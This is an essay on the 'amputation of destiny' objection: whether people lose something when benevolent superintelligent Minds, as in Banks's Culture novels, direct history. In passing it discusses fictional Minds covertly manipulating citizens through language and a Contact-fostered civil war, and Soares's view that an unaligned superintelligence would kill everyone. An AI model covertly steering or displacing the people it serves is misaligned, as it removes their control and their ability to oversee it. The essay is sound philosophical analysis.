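# The amputation-of-destiny objection to benevolent superintelligent stewards

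## The Culture, its Minds and the people they look after

The amputation-of-destiny objection is the argument that people would lose something valuable if far more capable machines took over the direction of history, even if those machines were kind and every human life went well. The name comes from *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took his example from the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Banks imagined a civilisation called the Culture, where enormously intelligent machines called Minds run the ships and habitats in which people live.

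A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. A benevolent steward is a superintelligence that holds decisive power over human affairs and uses it for people's good. In a passenger future, people live well, but a steward decides everything that shapes the course of history. The Culture comes close to being a passenger future, but details of Banks's design keep it from being one.

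### Life in the Culture

In the doctoral thesis *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, Norman counts ten books in Banks's series, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Banks described the society himself in *A few notes on The Culture*, a 1994 essay for a Usenet discussion group, as a loose federation that seven or eight humanoid species formed about nine thousand years earlier. About thirty trillion people belong to it. Banks calls them humans in the books, although they do not descend from the people of Earth.

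Most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals, spinning bands about ten million kilometres round that each circle a star and can hold perhaps fifty billion inhabitants. The Hub at the centre houses the controlling AI, often a Mind, which runs or helps to run transport, manufacturing, maintenance and communications. A Mind is tied more closely to a starship, as a brain is to a body. Drones rank below Minds and are individual AIs of roughly human intelligence. Factory machinery ranks lower still, and Banks keeps it well short of consciousness so that nobody has to do drudgery. For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed other AIs within broad limits. A new AI must want to live, to experience and to understand, and must find its own existence rewarding, but it isn't required to be kind to humans. Banks says only that it is "quite possible" that AIs would agree to further the aims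 of the civilisation that made them.

A Culture human is born healthy and can switch off pain, release mood-altering drugs from internal glands at will, and change sex over about a year. People normally live 350 to 400 years, about 300 of them in a body like that of someone in their mid-twenties. Those who want longer can choose to become biologically immortal, be transcribed into a machine, or be stored until times are more interesting. The Culture has no money or laws, and people work as a hobby. They keep one another in check mostly through manners. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to prevent another murder.

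Humans still vote. Any citizen may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. On local matters, those who can reasonably claim to be affected take part. A Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the result, while humans serve on a rota as something like liaison officers. Banks describes the levers of power as widely distributed "and very short". People on starships have less power still, though he writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests ask for a detour to watch a supernova, or for more parkland.

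At least one vote concerned more than parkland. Before the Idiran War, the great conflict of the series, ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight at all, and the minority declared itself neutral and split away. If the inhabitants actually decided that question, the Culture is not a passenger future in the strict sense. Critics tend to discount the voting. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), writes that a benevolent technocracy of AIs makes all the important decisions, and the literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (2009), says the Minds hold all the power. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, an academic article on the series, calls the political structure "somewhat unclear", which seems fair. Banks himself valued participation. He thought that real-world planned economies had always lacked the "decisive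 participation of the mass of the citizenry". He does not explain how much participation survives when the machine that carries out a decision also understands the issue far better than the voters. The destiny objection is easiest to assess against a purer case than his, in which the Minds decide questions of war and leave people to vote on matters like parkland.

Banks's best-known remark on the status of humans comes from a passage on travel, where he explains that starships can run themselves. Humans and drones are unnecessary to a ship, he writes, and rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The remark is about crewing ships, and it covers conscious machines of human-level intelligence as well as humans. He also estimates that no more than a tenth of the Culture's citizens are usually travelling in space at any one time. Quoting the line as his verdict on human life in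 the Culture therefore stretches it, though an Orbital's inhabitants can hardly be much more necessary to their Hub.

### Contact and Horza

Contact is the part of the Culture that finds and studies other civilisations and, when that seems prudent, deals with them. It often interferes in their affairs, and a branch called Special Circumstances does the dirtier work. The results can be terrible. Jacobs recounts the case of the Chelgrians, a species whose strict caste system Contact's Minds judged to be a near-absolute obstacle to their development. Contact secretly fostered an egalitarian movement among them, and billions died in the civil war that followed.

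Very few citizens work for Contact, and Banks warns that it no more typifies the Culture than an army typifies a peaceful country. But it matters to the other citizens too. The narrator of *Consider Phlebas* explains that the Culture could meet every demand of its citizens from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless". Contact's good works satisfied that urge, and the narrator calls them the sole justification for the easy life that everyone else led. In the novel, the machines have the urge as much as the humans do. In Banks's later notes, humans need Contact to feel "vicariously useful", whereas in the AIs a desire for experience has largely replaced that need. The usefulness is vicarious for almost everyone because others do the work.

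Banks introduced the Culture from an enemy's point of view. Horza, the protagonist of *Consider Phlebas*, is one of the last members of a species of doppelgangers and has sided with the Idirans, a religious empire bent on bringing other species under its god. A Culture agent, Perosteck Balveda, presses him to explain why. Heath writes that Horza's grievance on the surface is that the people of the Culture gave up their humanity to machines, but he finds a different one underneath. Horza wants a way of life with some depth and seriousness. The Idirans have this, for all their fanaticism, and Horza thinks the Culture has traded it for fun.

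Horza believes that the Culture puts an end to life's meaning, and the novel takes him seriously, but he is a poor advocate for the narrower claim that people lose something when kind machines take charge. Only his more superficial complaint is about the Minds. His deeper one would make him dislike any rich and frivolous society, even one in which humans made every decision. He also fights in a war that takes 851.4 billion lives, on the side of the Idirans, who would give other species no more say over their own future than the Minds do.

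### Manipulation, and what remains without it

Much of the suspicion of the Culture concerns manipulation. *the culture novels as a dystopia*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers an "oppositional reading" that deliberately departs from the one Banks intended. It argues that the population is too uniform. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, counts as an eccentric, yet he shares nearly all of his neighbours' values. There appear to be no sociopaths. Nobody raises an army of clones, although the Culture has the resources for it, and nearly everyone is content with just enough children to replace the population. The post infers that the Minds control people through genetic changes or very subtle propaganda, and that the values of the founding Minds have been locked in ever since.

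Some of this is guesswork. The author refuses on principle to explain any feature by the needs of the story, and Banks's notes attribute the birth rate to convention. The point about propaganda has better support in the text. A reader who replied to the LessWrong post quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* about Marain, the language the Minds designed for the Culture. In it, a drone watching over Gurgeh has learned from its briefing that Culture people who go a long time without speaking Marain begin to think and act differently. Jacobs also sees the language as a tool for shaping its speakers' minds.

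Even if the Minds never lied, never altered a gene or a grammar without consent, and never nudged a voter, they would still fly the ships, plan production, and conduct diplomacy and war. They would do these things far better than anyone else, and people would be foolish to refuse them. The destiny objection concerns people's lack of control over their civilization, which would remain without the manipulation and calls for a different remedy. A law against interfering with weaker minds could deal with manipulation, and Yudkowsky has an imaginary opponent propose such a law, on the ground that the trouble with the Culture is "the meddling, not the Minds". Yudkowsky answers that he meant something else.

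The replies to the LessWrong post show that people can agree on the facts of this condition and still either accept it or recoil from it. One reader compares the humans of the Culture to a beloved family dog, which enjoys comfort, kindness and medicine it could never have invented, and controls almost nothing. Another grants that humanity has lost much of its power and prefers it that way. He writes that if his life depended on a game of chess against Kasparov, he would let the chess program Stockfish choose the moves, and that a Culture in which humans had the last word would have lost the Idiran War. That is a serious reason for handing over control, but it leaves open whether the person who does so has given up anything worth having.

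### What the critics find, and what a novel can prove

Heath and Jacobs agree about who holds power in the Culture but disagree about what is wrong with it. Heath starts from the idea that cultures used to compete by sustaining institutions that worked. Once technology has solved the problems those institutions were for, a culture can spread only by its appeal, and the Culture is the most contagious of all. But people lose a source of meaning. Work gave them a sense of achievement because something depended on it, whereas little changes when somebody drops a hobby. Contact gives them a mission instead. Because that mission is to make other societies more like the Culture, it is also how the Culture reproduces itself.

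Jacobs doubts that the Culture's people are so completely content. He cites scenes where people who can have anything still want what is scarce. Gurgeh cheats to win a game, and citizens who could enjoy a perfect simulation of a concert compete so hard for real seats in the stadium that they reinvent money. Jacobs also notes that the Minds of Special Circumstances often misjudge outsiders, and he suspects that their power is mostly control over people who speak their language and use their drugs. He concludes that a society with no internal struggles will always look for struggles outside itself.

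Heath better explains why Contact matters to the billions who will never serve in it, but Jacobs reads the Culture's people more closely. A man who cheats at a game evidently thinks the game matters, which is evidence against Heath's view that hobbies are always frivolous at bottom. Neither critic, however, isolates what the Minds contribute. Their worry is chiefly about abundance, whereas the destiny objection is about who makes the decisions. If unconscious machinery supplied the same plenty and no superior intelligence existed, Heath's hobbies would be just as optional and Jacobs's citizens would want a struggle just as much.

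The novels are of limited use as evidence. They cannot show that superintelligent machines would be kind, or that people would be happy in their care, because Banks chose to make both true. They also don't describe humanity's own prospects, since, as UnHerd (2019) points out, they are not set in Earth's future. Banks told *Wired* in 1996, in a remark that Jacobs quotes, that he was not convinced humanity could ever become the Culture, whose people had altered their inheritance and were "just too nice". The need for a plot also distorts the picture. Novels need conflict, Jacobs concedes, so Contact plays a leading part in all of them while the contented billions stay mostly out of sight. Nor can any novelist portray a superintelligence from the inside, because, as one reader of Yudkowsky's essay remarks of Banks, he had only a human brain with which to imagine the Minds.

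A novel can describe a case in enough detail for readers to find out what they want. When the Culture is used this way, its facts are stipulations that anyone may change, for example by lengthening people's lives, abolishing the manipulation or cancelling the war. A complaint is about stewardship, rather than Banks's story, if it persists after such changes.

Some people who build AI treat the Culture as a goal, most recently Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) develops AI models. *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, The Economist's article on its July 2026 interview with him, reports his forecast that work will become optional and money meaningless. According to the historian Niall Ferguson, in *AI’s Future Looks More Like Sci-Fi Than History*, Musk said in the interview that his ideas about AI's impact came straight from Banks. HuffPost's *Economist*, a Greek report on the same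 conversation, adds that when the interviewer reminded him that Banks was a socialist, Musk said he had in mind something more like *Star Trek*. In *Elon Musk’s version* (2026), a summary Il Foglio wrote with an AI tool, he predicts that humans will no longer be in charge, and says that chimpanzees could hardly lead a civilisation more intelligent than themselves. Diário de Notícias' *A “Cultura” de amanhãs pós-escassez vendida por Musk e outros 'technolords'* quotes an undated post in which he tells people to read the Culture books for a better sense of this future. The newspaper also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those drawn to such a society, but it quotes neither of them naming the Culture, and the abundance they talk about does not require Minds in charge. It also reports Musk's argument that people must merge with machines through brain implants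 so that AIs do not come to treat them as pets.

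## The argument that the Minds take humanity's story away

*Amputation of Destiny* is part of Yudkowsky's series of posts on fun theory, his name for the study of what would make a future worth living in. He starts with some faults of the Culture that have little to do with who is in charge. Its games are very complicated, but nothing lasting in a player's life depends on them. Someone who wants something asks a Mind how to get it, and the Mind provides it, where a good teacher might refuse. People don't get smarter as they age, although Yudkowsky thinks they should obviously grow into Minds themselves. He then uses a children's book to explain what he considers the Culture's main problem.

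### Aslan and the children

In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children enter Narnia, which the White Witch has kept in winter for a hundred years, and join the talking lion Aslan against her. Yudkowsky argues that the children contribute little. Aslan was already leading an army before they arrived, he defeats the Witch, and the story gives no obvious reason why he needs them. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would have made more sense without Aslan, with the children leading the armies themselves. He sees the same superfluous character in Christianity, which Lewis's book retells as a parable, and in the Culture, where the Minds have Aslan's role.

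One reader replied that Aslan made the creatures he rules, whereas people made the Minds. The reader added that Narnia has one lion with one purpose, whereas the Culture has millions of Minds with no single goal. The number of Minds makes little difference to the humans, who lack that power either way. The point about who made whom is more interesting, because a civilisation that builds its own stewards has at least done something that the children never did. Still, the Culture's present citizens can hardly take credit for what their distant ancestors built.

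A bigger weakness of the comparison with Narnia is that it relies on readers' tastes. Readers want heroes who matter to the plot, but a faun freezing in the Witch's winter wants the winter to end and won't mind that a lion ended it. The comparison mostly helps us judge what makes a good story, which is a different question from what makes a good place to live.

### The comparison and the denials

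Yudkowsky then asks whether readers wouldn't prefer to live with the Culture's technology, lifespan, health, wealth, freedom and opportunity but without any Minds around "to usurp the role of main character". An imaginary reader objects that he doesn't want any version of the Culture in which he lives four hundred years at a constant IQ and then dies. Yudkowsky tells him to assume that problem is solved, so the comparison now includes long life and the promise of growth.

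"Main character" is Yudkowsky's phrase for humanity's present position in the story of intelligent life. It can mean the ablest agent, the most influential one, or the one the story is about. In a novel, one character is usually all three, but this need not be so. A history can be about a king even if his physician is far abler and his regent has more influence. Yudkowsky does not say which sense he means, and the force of his question depends on it.

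He then spends much of the essay answering imagined transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the present limits of human biology. They treat the question as a betrayal and accuse him of wanting to forbid or enslave minds smarter than humans because he can't bear anyone being better than he is. He answers that he already believes the universe is large enough to contain vast numbers of minds far more impressive than his own, and that if this thought could crush someone's spirit, it may as well do so now. He also doesn't want biological humans to stay as they are forever with Minds as their slaves, since he has just said that people should grow into Minds at a pace that suits them.

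These denials narrow the claim considerably. Yudkowsky objects to new superintelligences "on your same playing field" while existing people still have growing up to do, but not to greater minds in distant galaxies or greater minds that humans eventually become. He asks whether people should grow first and then decide what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it, or whether a machine should decide for them and start producing Minds at once. He also limits the claim in time. He suggests that people might prefer to remain the main characters "for now", and that new people might later begin life as Minds or have an emotional makeup that doesn't leave them feeling overshadowed.

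### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky doesn't set his argument out as a proof, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. Two futures give people the same health, lifespan, wealth, freedom and chance to grow.
2. In one of them, superior minds settle the matters that shape history. In the other, no superior minds exist and people settle those matters.
3. People who understood both futures would prefer the one without superior minds.
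4. Human preferences are the only material from which anyone can judge futures.
5. The presence of superior minds is therefore a cost, even when the minds are kind.

The argument concludes only that humanity loses something by having the Minds, and leaves open how much. A person could accept all five steps and still welcome the Minds, because in practice they might bring cures and safety that outweigh the loss. Yudkowsky claims even less than step five. He calls the preference only "highly informative", not conclusive, and he asks what people would choose if they had both options and nobody needed to make a heroic sacrifice.

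### Whether the two futures can match

One of the imaginary transhumanists protests that the comparison is silly, since nobody can remove the Minds and keep the technology and wealth. Yudkowsky answers that the man has just admitted that the Minds are a necessary evil. The transhumanist denies this, and he is right. An orchestra cannot play without musicians, but nobody concludes that musicians are a necessary evil. Something indispensable may be bad, indifferent or good in itself, depending on whether people would still want it if they could have its benefits without it. Most patients would gladly skip an operation if they could be cured without it, whereas many concertgoers would still want musicians even if they could hear the music without them.

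So Yudkowsky's reply about what must be given up works only against someone who already prefers the world without Minds. But the protest that the comparison is impossible also fails. Nobody can have the cure without the operation, yet we can still learn how people feel about the operation by asking whether they would want the cure without it. We can use an impossible comparison to find out what people value, provided that they can tell what they are imagining.

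That proviso causes more trouble, because something has to run the Orbitals, plan production and spot an approaching fleet. People doing this unaided would hardly match the Minds' results. One reader of the essay argued that human societies need something like the Minds for protection, because men seeking glory have destroyed so many societies. If unconscious machinery does the work as well as the Minds do, it may end up making the same decisions, and people will again lack control, this time with no conscious being in charge. Yudkowsky seems aware of this, since he asks separately whether people would want a non-sentient superintelligence to decide on their behalf. The future without Minds therefore needs machines that can deliver nearly anything people ask for but let people decide what to ask for. Readers can imagine such machines, whether or not anyone can build them.

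The promise of growth could produce new Minds. Another reader pointed out that among six billion people someone will want to grow very fast, and that the first person to reach the level of a Mind could make everyone else's efforts superfluous, just as a machine would. The comparison also depends on what "freedom" means. If it includes a say in the decisions that shape one's society, the futures can't be equally free if they differ over who makes those decisions. The comparison makes sense only if "freedom" means being able to live one's own life as one likes, which the Culture offers in abundance.

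The comparison also leaves out the Minds, who are conscious too, so the two futures match only for the humans. The future with Minds contains many more lives, enormous and apparently contented, and anyone who counts those lives will deny that the futures are otherwise equal. Yudkowsky would have to answer that he is asking what existing people stand to lose, not which universe holds the most good. He says something close to this when an imaginary critic complains that he is too concerned about the six billion people who happen to be alive. He replies that a future that begins by stepping on their faces has begun badly.

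### Hanson's complaint about wish lists

Step three is a prediction about people, and some of the essay's first readers did not react as it predicts. One wrote that he would definitely want superintelligences nearby, if only for the sake of diversity. He added that he did not expect to be the main character of the story anyway, so he saw no reason to care. Another asked to be sent to the Culture and told anyone whose life lost its meaning as a result to modify themselves instead. A few comments on a futurist blog are weak evidence about humanity at large. But the first reader's remark about the main character points to a fact that the phrase obscures. Almost no individual has a leading part in history now, so if the Minds take something, they take it from people collectively.

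A reader who signed himself Unknown went further, guessing that if an AI followed humanity's considered wishes, most people would be happy with what it did and Yudkowsky would be horrified. Yudkowsky listed four possible reasons for such a difference. He might have moved further than others towards reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has adjusted his judgements and principles until they fit together. He might also have made an unusual mistake, be "an evil mutant", or have settled into an uncommon but consistent outlook.

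The economist Robin Hanson saw little evidence that harder thinking explained why Yudkowsky's tastes differed from other people's, and no reason to expect those tastes to influence the future much. He therefore questioned the use of reading Yudkowsky's "wish lists", and suggested that Yudkowsky argue for his intuitions and engage with the relevant work in moral philosophy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had described what troubled him about the Minds and offered Narnia as a simpler case, rather than merely announcing that the Minds were a problem. He did not see how anyone could argue about terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, except by sharing the mental images that bring out the preference. He asked Hanson to state a contrary view and show what a different sort of argument for it would look like. He said the essays were meant to retain people who turned away from transhumanism,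 or from life itself, because they could not picture a future in which they would be happy. They were also meant to show that the present world does not look like the work of a god who cares about human flourishing.

Yudkowsky has the stronger position on method, because philosophers routinely defend claims about what is valuable in itself by describing cases, and there may be no other way to begin. His essays could also help someone picture a happy future even if few others shared the picture. But Hanson is right that the argument needs more, because step three is about what people in general would prefer, and one man's reaction to a story about a lion is weak evidence of that.

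There was also more to argue about than Yudkowsky allowed. One can ask whether the preference is terminal, meaning that people want to run their own affairs for its own sake. One reader doubted it, remarking that when the tap breaks we call a plumber and do not brood over our lost self-reliance. If people want to run their own affairs only because they can't trust anyone else to do it well, a trustworthy Mind removes the reason. One can also ask whether the preference survives when someone describes the same choice differently, a question psychologists know a good deal about.

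### The pull of the familiar

People today have no superior minds above them, so preferring a future without Minds also means preferring to keep one large thing as it is. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group received. In that other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. The same bias might lead citizens of the Culture to vote to keep the Minds by a similar margin.

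Yudkowsky's wording strengthens the suspicion. He asks whether we would like to "stay on" as main characters, and he writes of usurping, stealing and amputating. These words present a change as a loss, and people tend to give losses more weight than gains. Bostrom and Ord recount the best-known demonstration, a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman posed about a disease that threatens 600 lives. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it. A less emotive version of Yudkowsky's question, such as whether people would rather live with or without wiser neighbours who look after public affairs, would probably get fewer objections.

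The closest experimental evidence comes from another thought experiment, the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* uses the wording from his later book *The Examined Life* (1989). Nozick asks readers to imagine a machine that can supply any experience, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace, and to say whether they would plug in. People are usually reluctant. Many philosophers concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, and in particular that they want contact with reality. Yudkowsky's comparison has a similar structure. Both keep or improve something that people obviously want, change one other thing, and treat the resulting preference as evidence that the other thing matters.

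De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, challenged the conclusion by reversing the thought experiment. In his version, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to unplug. De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates. When the story did not describe the life outside, 54 per cent chose reality. The figure was 13 per cent when the real life was in prison, and 50 per cent when it was that of a rich artist in Monaco.

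If people cared mainly about reality, far more of them should have left. De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. But the sample was small. If the students were divided evenly among the three stories, the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is one person. About half the students were also willing to give up everything they knew for a life they had been told nothing about, which is hard to explain by a preference for the familiar. Those who stayed may also have had reasons other than bias, since a person who unplugs loses friends, family and unfinished projects, and it isn't irrational to mind that. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends the sceptical reading, adding risk aversion as a further cause of people's reluctance and pointing to users who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

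Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, argued that the reversed scenarios had biases of their own and looked for a version with fewer. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised people's willingness to accept the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking them to judge on behalf of a stranger, with no status quo to protect, produced a difference of 40 points. Weijers concluded that this last version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's general functioning. Both pills are less artificial and less disruptive than a life on a machine, so the comparison helps show whether people who refuse the machine are objecting only to being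 connected to it.

None of these studies asked about benevolent stewards. Nozick's machine deceives its users, but the Minds could be open about what they do. De Brigard's students had to give up their friends to leave the machine, while Yudkowsky's comparison lets people keep everyone in their lives. Still, a shift of 40 points is large enough to warrant caution about a preference based on a single description, so one answer to Yudkowsky's question, in his wording, is weak evidence of a settled value.

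De Brigard's method suggests a better way to ask. Suppose a visitor tells you that kind and very capable Minds have secretly steered human history for centuries, preventing some wars and arranging some discoveries. They now offer to leave, and they can guarantee that health, wealth and safety will not suffer. Would you ask them to go? Someone who would has the preference that Yudkowsky's argument needs, while someone who would keep the Minds but would never have invited them in is probably attached to whatever arrangement happens to exist. Many people may well want the Minds gone and be angry about the past, though part of the anger would be about the secrecy.

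### Applying the reversal test

Bostrom and Ord offer a test for status quo bias that needs no survey. They devised it for people who think that raising human intelligence would be bad, even by safe and affordable means. If these people also deny that lowering it would be good, they must believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few points on a long scale can have that property, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were one of them. The burden of proof then falls on those who want no change in either direction. They can sometimes meet it. The present level may have evolved for good reasons that still hold, the losses from making the change may outweigh the gains, or the risks may be too great. If they have no such explanation, status quo bias is the likely one.

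The scale to test here is how much control people have over the course of history. The passenger future lowers it nearly to zero, which Yudkowsky considers a loss. He plainly wouldn't object to raising it, since he wants people to become far more capable than they are and eventually to decide what happens to a galaxy. He never claims that the present amount of control is ideal, so he doesn't have to explain why it would happen to be. Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar case, that of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes the genetic enhancement of children but also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over how their children turn out. They say his view may therefore pass the test, and Yudkowsky's passes for the same reason. A more conservative version of the objection, on which humans should neither hand over control nor ever gain much more of it, does fail the test.

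Someone might choose a different scale, such as the share of important decisions that superior minds make. That share is now zero and can't go any lower, so there is no opposite change to consider. Nor is it suspicious to think that zero is best, since most people think the same about the share of elections that are rigged. The argument about coincidence applies to points in the middle of a scale and is much weaker at the ends.

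Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test. In their example, a chemical in the water supply threatens to dull everyone's mind, and people use a permanent gene therapy to cancel the effect. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody intervenes. Poisoning the water again to prevent this would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord conclude that raising intelligence would have been good in the first place.

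A parallel story about stewards seems to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose that an illness impairs everyone's judgement in public affairs, and people build a steward to make the decisions they can no longer make well. When the illness passes, they can manage their affairs as well as the steward does. Most would surely thank it and take back control, much as a patient who recovers from a coma expects his guardian to stop signing for him. By then the steward is the status quo, so attachment to the status quo cannot explain the wish to end its rule. The example works only because we assume that people would manage equally well. If dismissing the steward would lead to deaths, it is much less obvious that they should do so.

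Bostrom and Ord say that the simple Reversal Test gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large, and handing history over to superintelligences is among the largest changes possible. They also mostly set aside the idea that an outcome's value can depend on how it came about. Yudkowsky's complaint may rest on that idea, since his two futures are equally pleasant and differ in who brings things about.

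### Whose preferences count

Yudkowsky supports step four with a single sentence, that there is "nothing except our own preferences, out of which to construct the Future". If he is right, the charge of status quo bias is weaker. Bostrom and Ord discuss an experiment in which students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. They allow that this may not be a mistake, since people may grow fond of what they own, and it is rational to keep a thing one is fond of. Status quo bias is an error only when someone is trying to judge which option is really better. If human preferences are all there is to go on, fondness for being the main character counts along with the other preferences.

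But someone born in the Culture is presumably just as fond of the Minds, and would feel their departure as an amputation too. Yudkowsky's argument then gives people on Earth a reason not to create Minds without giving the Culture's citizens any reason to get rid of theirs. He may want only that, since he speaks throughout of people "as we exist already created" and expects that other kinds of people could live happily in the Minds' shadow. The essay's harsher claim, that the Minds are what is wrong with the Culture, needs more support than this.

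An argument of this form may also prove too much. An aristocrat in 1789 might have preferred a France with the same wealth and culture but no ambitious commoners taking the leading parts. Perhaps every aristocrat, fully informed, would have agreed. Yet we count the commoners' rise as little or no objection to the revolution. A wish to remain important can be mere jealousy of one's position, as Yudkowsky's imaginary critics suggest. To answer them, he has to show that losing control to the Minds differs from losing a privilege. The obvious difference is that the commoners wanted a share of power that the aristocrats had kept from them, whereas the Minds leave people with no real share at all. That answer depends on who makes the decisions, not on the mere presence of somebody cleverer.

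### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said since

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares returned to these questions in an October 2022 essay, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, which Rob Bensinger helped to write and which links to *Amputation of Destiny*. Soares agrees that there is no external standard of value and that any judgement about the future has to start from something in human brains. But he argues that values can come from human brains without being only about humans. People can care about strangers, machines and aliens for their own sake, and their deeper values can overrule shallower ones such as xenophobia. This is a better version of step four because it explains how to discount the aristocrat's preference. The preference is real, but he may not keep it if he honestly considers what else he cares about.

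Soares is much more positive about the company of other minds than the 2008 essay is. He believes machines can be people, and he hopes humans will one day build some as friends and partners. He even suspects that meeting aliens would be better than being alone, although humanity would then control less of the universe. This is easier to reconcile with a wish to have no one in charge of us than with a wish to be the main characters in the story of intelligent life. The aliens he imagines have the same level of technology as we do by the time we meet, and they trade with us as equals.

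Soares also applies the with-and-without comparison to the practical question of whether to build superintelligence at all. He thinks a humanity that never built it would lose most of what the future could offer. He guesses, very roughly, at odds of four to one that aliens or their machines would eventually overpower such a humanity. Even without aliens, he would consider permanent abstention a huge tragedy compared with how good the future could be. On this view, the Minds, or something as capable, are indispensable. But Soares does not conclude that they should run everything. He finds it entirely plausible that a well-designed superintelligence would set some limits for safety and hand many of the choices about the future back to people. His position keeps the most defensible part of Yudkowsky's complaint but drops the suggestion that humanity would be better off with no greater minds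 nearby.

The two men have since devoted most of their public effort to a more urgent danger, the threat superintelligence poses to human survival, which is the subject of their joint book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In his essay, Soares says he expects a superintelligence built without much understanding of its reasoning to kill everyone and fill the universe with something worthless. If he is right, humanity will not get a kind steward by default, and people will face the question of whether to accept one only if they have already solved the harder problem of making it kind.

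## Whether human action matters less beside greater minds

Taken most literally, Yudkowsky's complaint about losing the role of main character is that people might stop being important if far abler machines ran the world. His critics read it this way when they call it envy. But the ablest agent, the most influential one and the one the story is about are often different people. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his manuscripts. If Brod had obeyed, one of the ablest writers of the twentieth century would have had hardly any influence on it. Gavrilo Princip, the student who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, had enormous influence and no remarkable ability. A family's story of a child's long illness is about the child, even if a surgeon is abler and does more to decide how the illness ends.

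In a passenger future, the Minds are both the ablest agents and the most influential, but these roles too could be separated. Minds could far surpass people and still leave every decision to them, while a fairly dull machine could control history. Losing influence is therefore a separate complaint from being outclassed. Superior ability also doesn't determine whom the story is about, since most of Banks's novels follow humans and keep the Minds largely in the background. Apart from these concerns, it is not obvious that human action matters less just because someone else is much better at nearly everything.

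### Importance as a share

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) distinguishes importance from value. Something is important if it has, or brings about, enough value to make a real difference, and important things deserve attention. He cites Walt Whitman, who spent a week tending soldiers wounded in the American Civil War and then wrote to his mother that nothing "we call trouble" seemed worth talking about. Ordinary troubles still hurt as much as before, but they no longer deserved much attention beside the soldiers' injuries.

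Kahane's later paper *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* defines importance more exactly. A thing's importance within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value there, compared with other things in that domain. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, apart from what it leads to. The domain can be anything from one person's career to the whole universe, so a slip of the tongue that offends a client may be a disaster for a career but unimportant in history. Kahane points out that Ben Jonson, an important Elizabethan writer, would have been far more important if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's own influence had stayed the same.

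In the simplest cases, importance works like a share of the total value in a domain. If human lives and achievements are worth 100 units and nothing else in the domain has any value, humanity's share is 100 per cent. If Minds then arrive whose own lives and achievements are worth 9,900 units, humanity's share falls to 1 per cent. If the Minds also cure diseases and double the value of human life to 200 units, humanity's share rises only to about 2 per cent, so it has still lost about 98 per cent of its importance even though people's lives are twice as good.

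The figures are invented, and real cases seldom divide this neatly because, as Kahane notes, several causes often combine to produce one result. They still show how people could lose something while every human life improves, which is the claim behind the destiny objection. *On Keeping Things in Proportion* (2019), a philosophical paper on a similar view called Proportionalism, explains that on such a view, the more there is that matters, the less it is fitting to care about each thing.

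Another philosopher, David Benatar, doubts that importance is purely comparative. Something can have more value than anything else around without having much, just as the bowhead whale may be the longest-lived animal in the universe even though its two-century lifespan is very short on a cosmic timescale. If importance requires some absolute amount of value, human achievements keep whatever importance they had when the Minds arrive. Kahane replies that nobody can say where such a threshold lies, and that we normally set it by looking at what else is around, as we do with words like "large". He seems right about how people use the word "important". But his reply also makes the loss look smaller, because human achievements could become less important without losing any of their value, just as a six-foot man is no longer tall among basketball players but is still six feet.

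Greater minds might reduce value itself in one way, by making intelligence less rare. Kahane observes that a broken antique statue is worth more if few others like it survive, and he thinks intelligence would similarly be more precious if it existed only on Earth. But greater minds would not make human intelligence less rare, just as building cathedrals does not make ancient Greek statues less rare.

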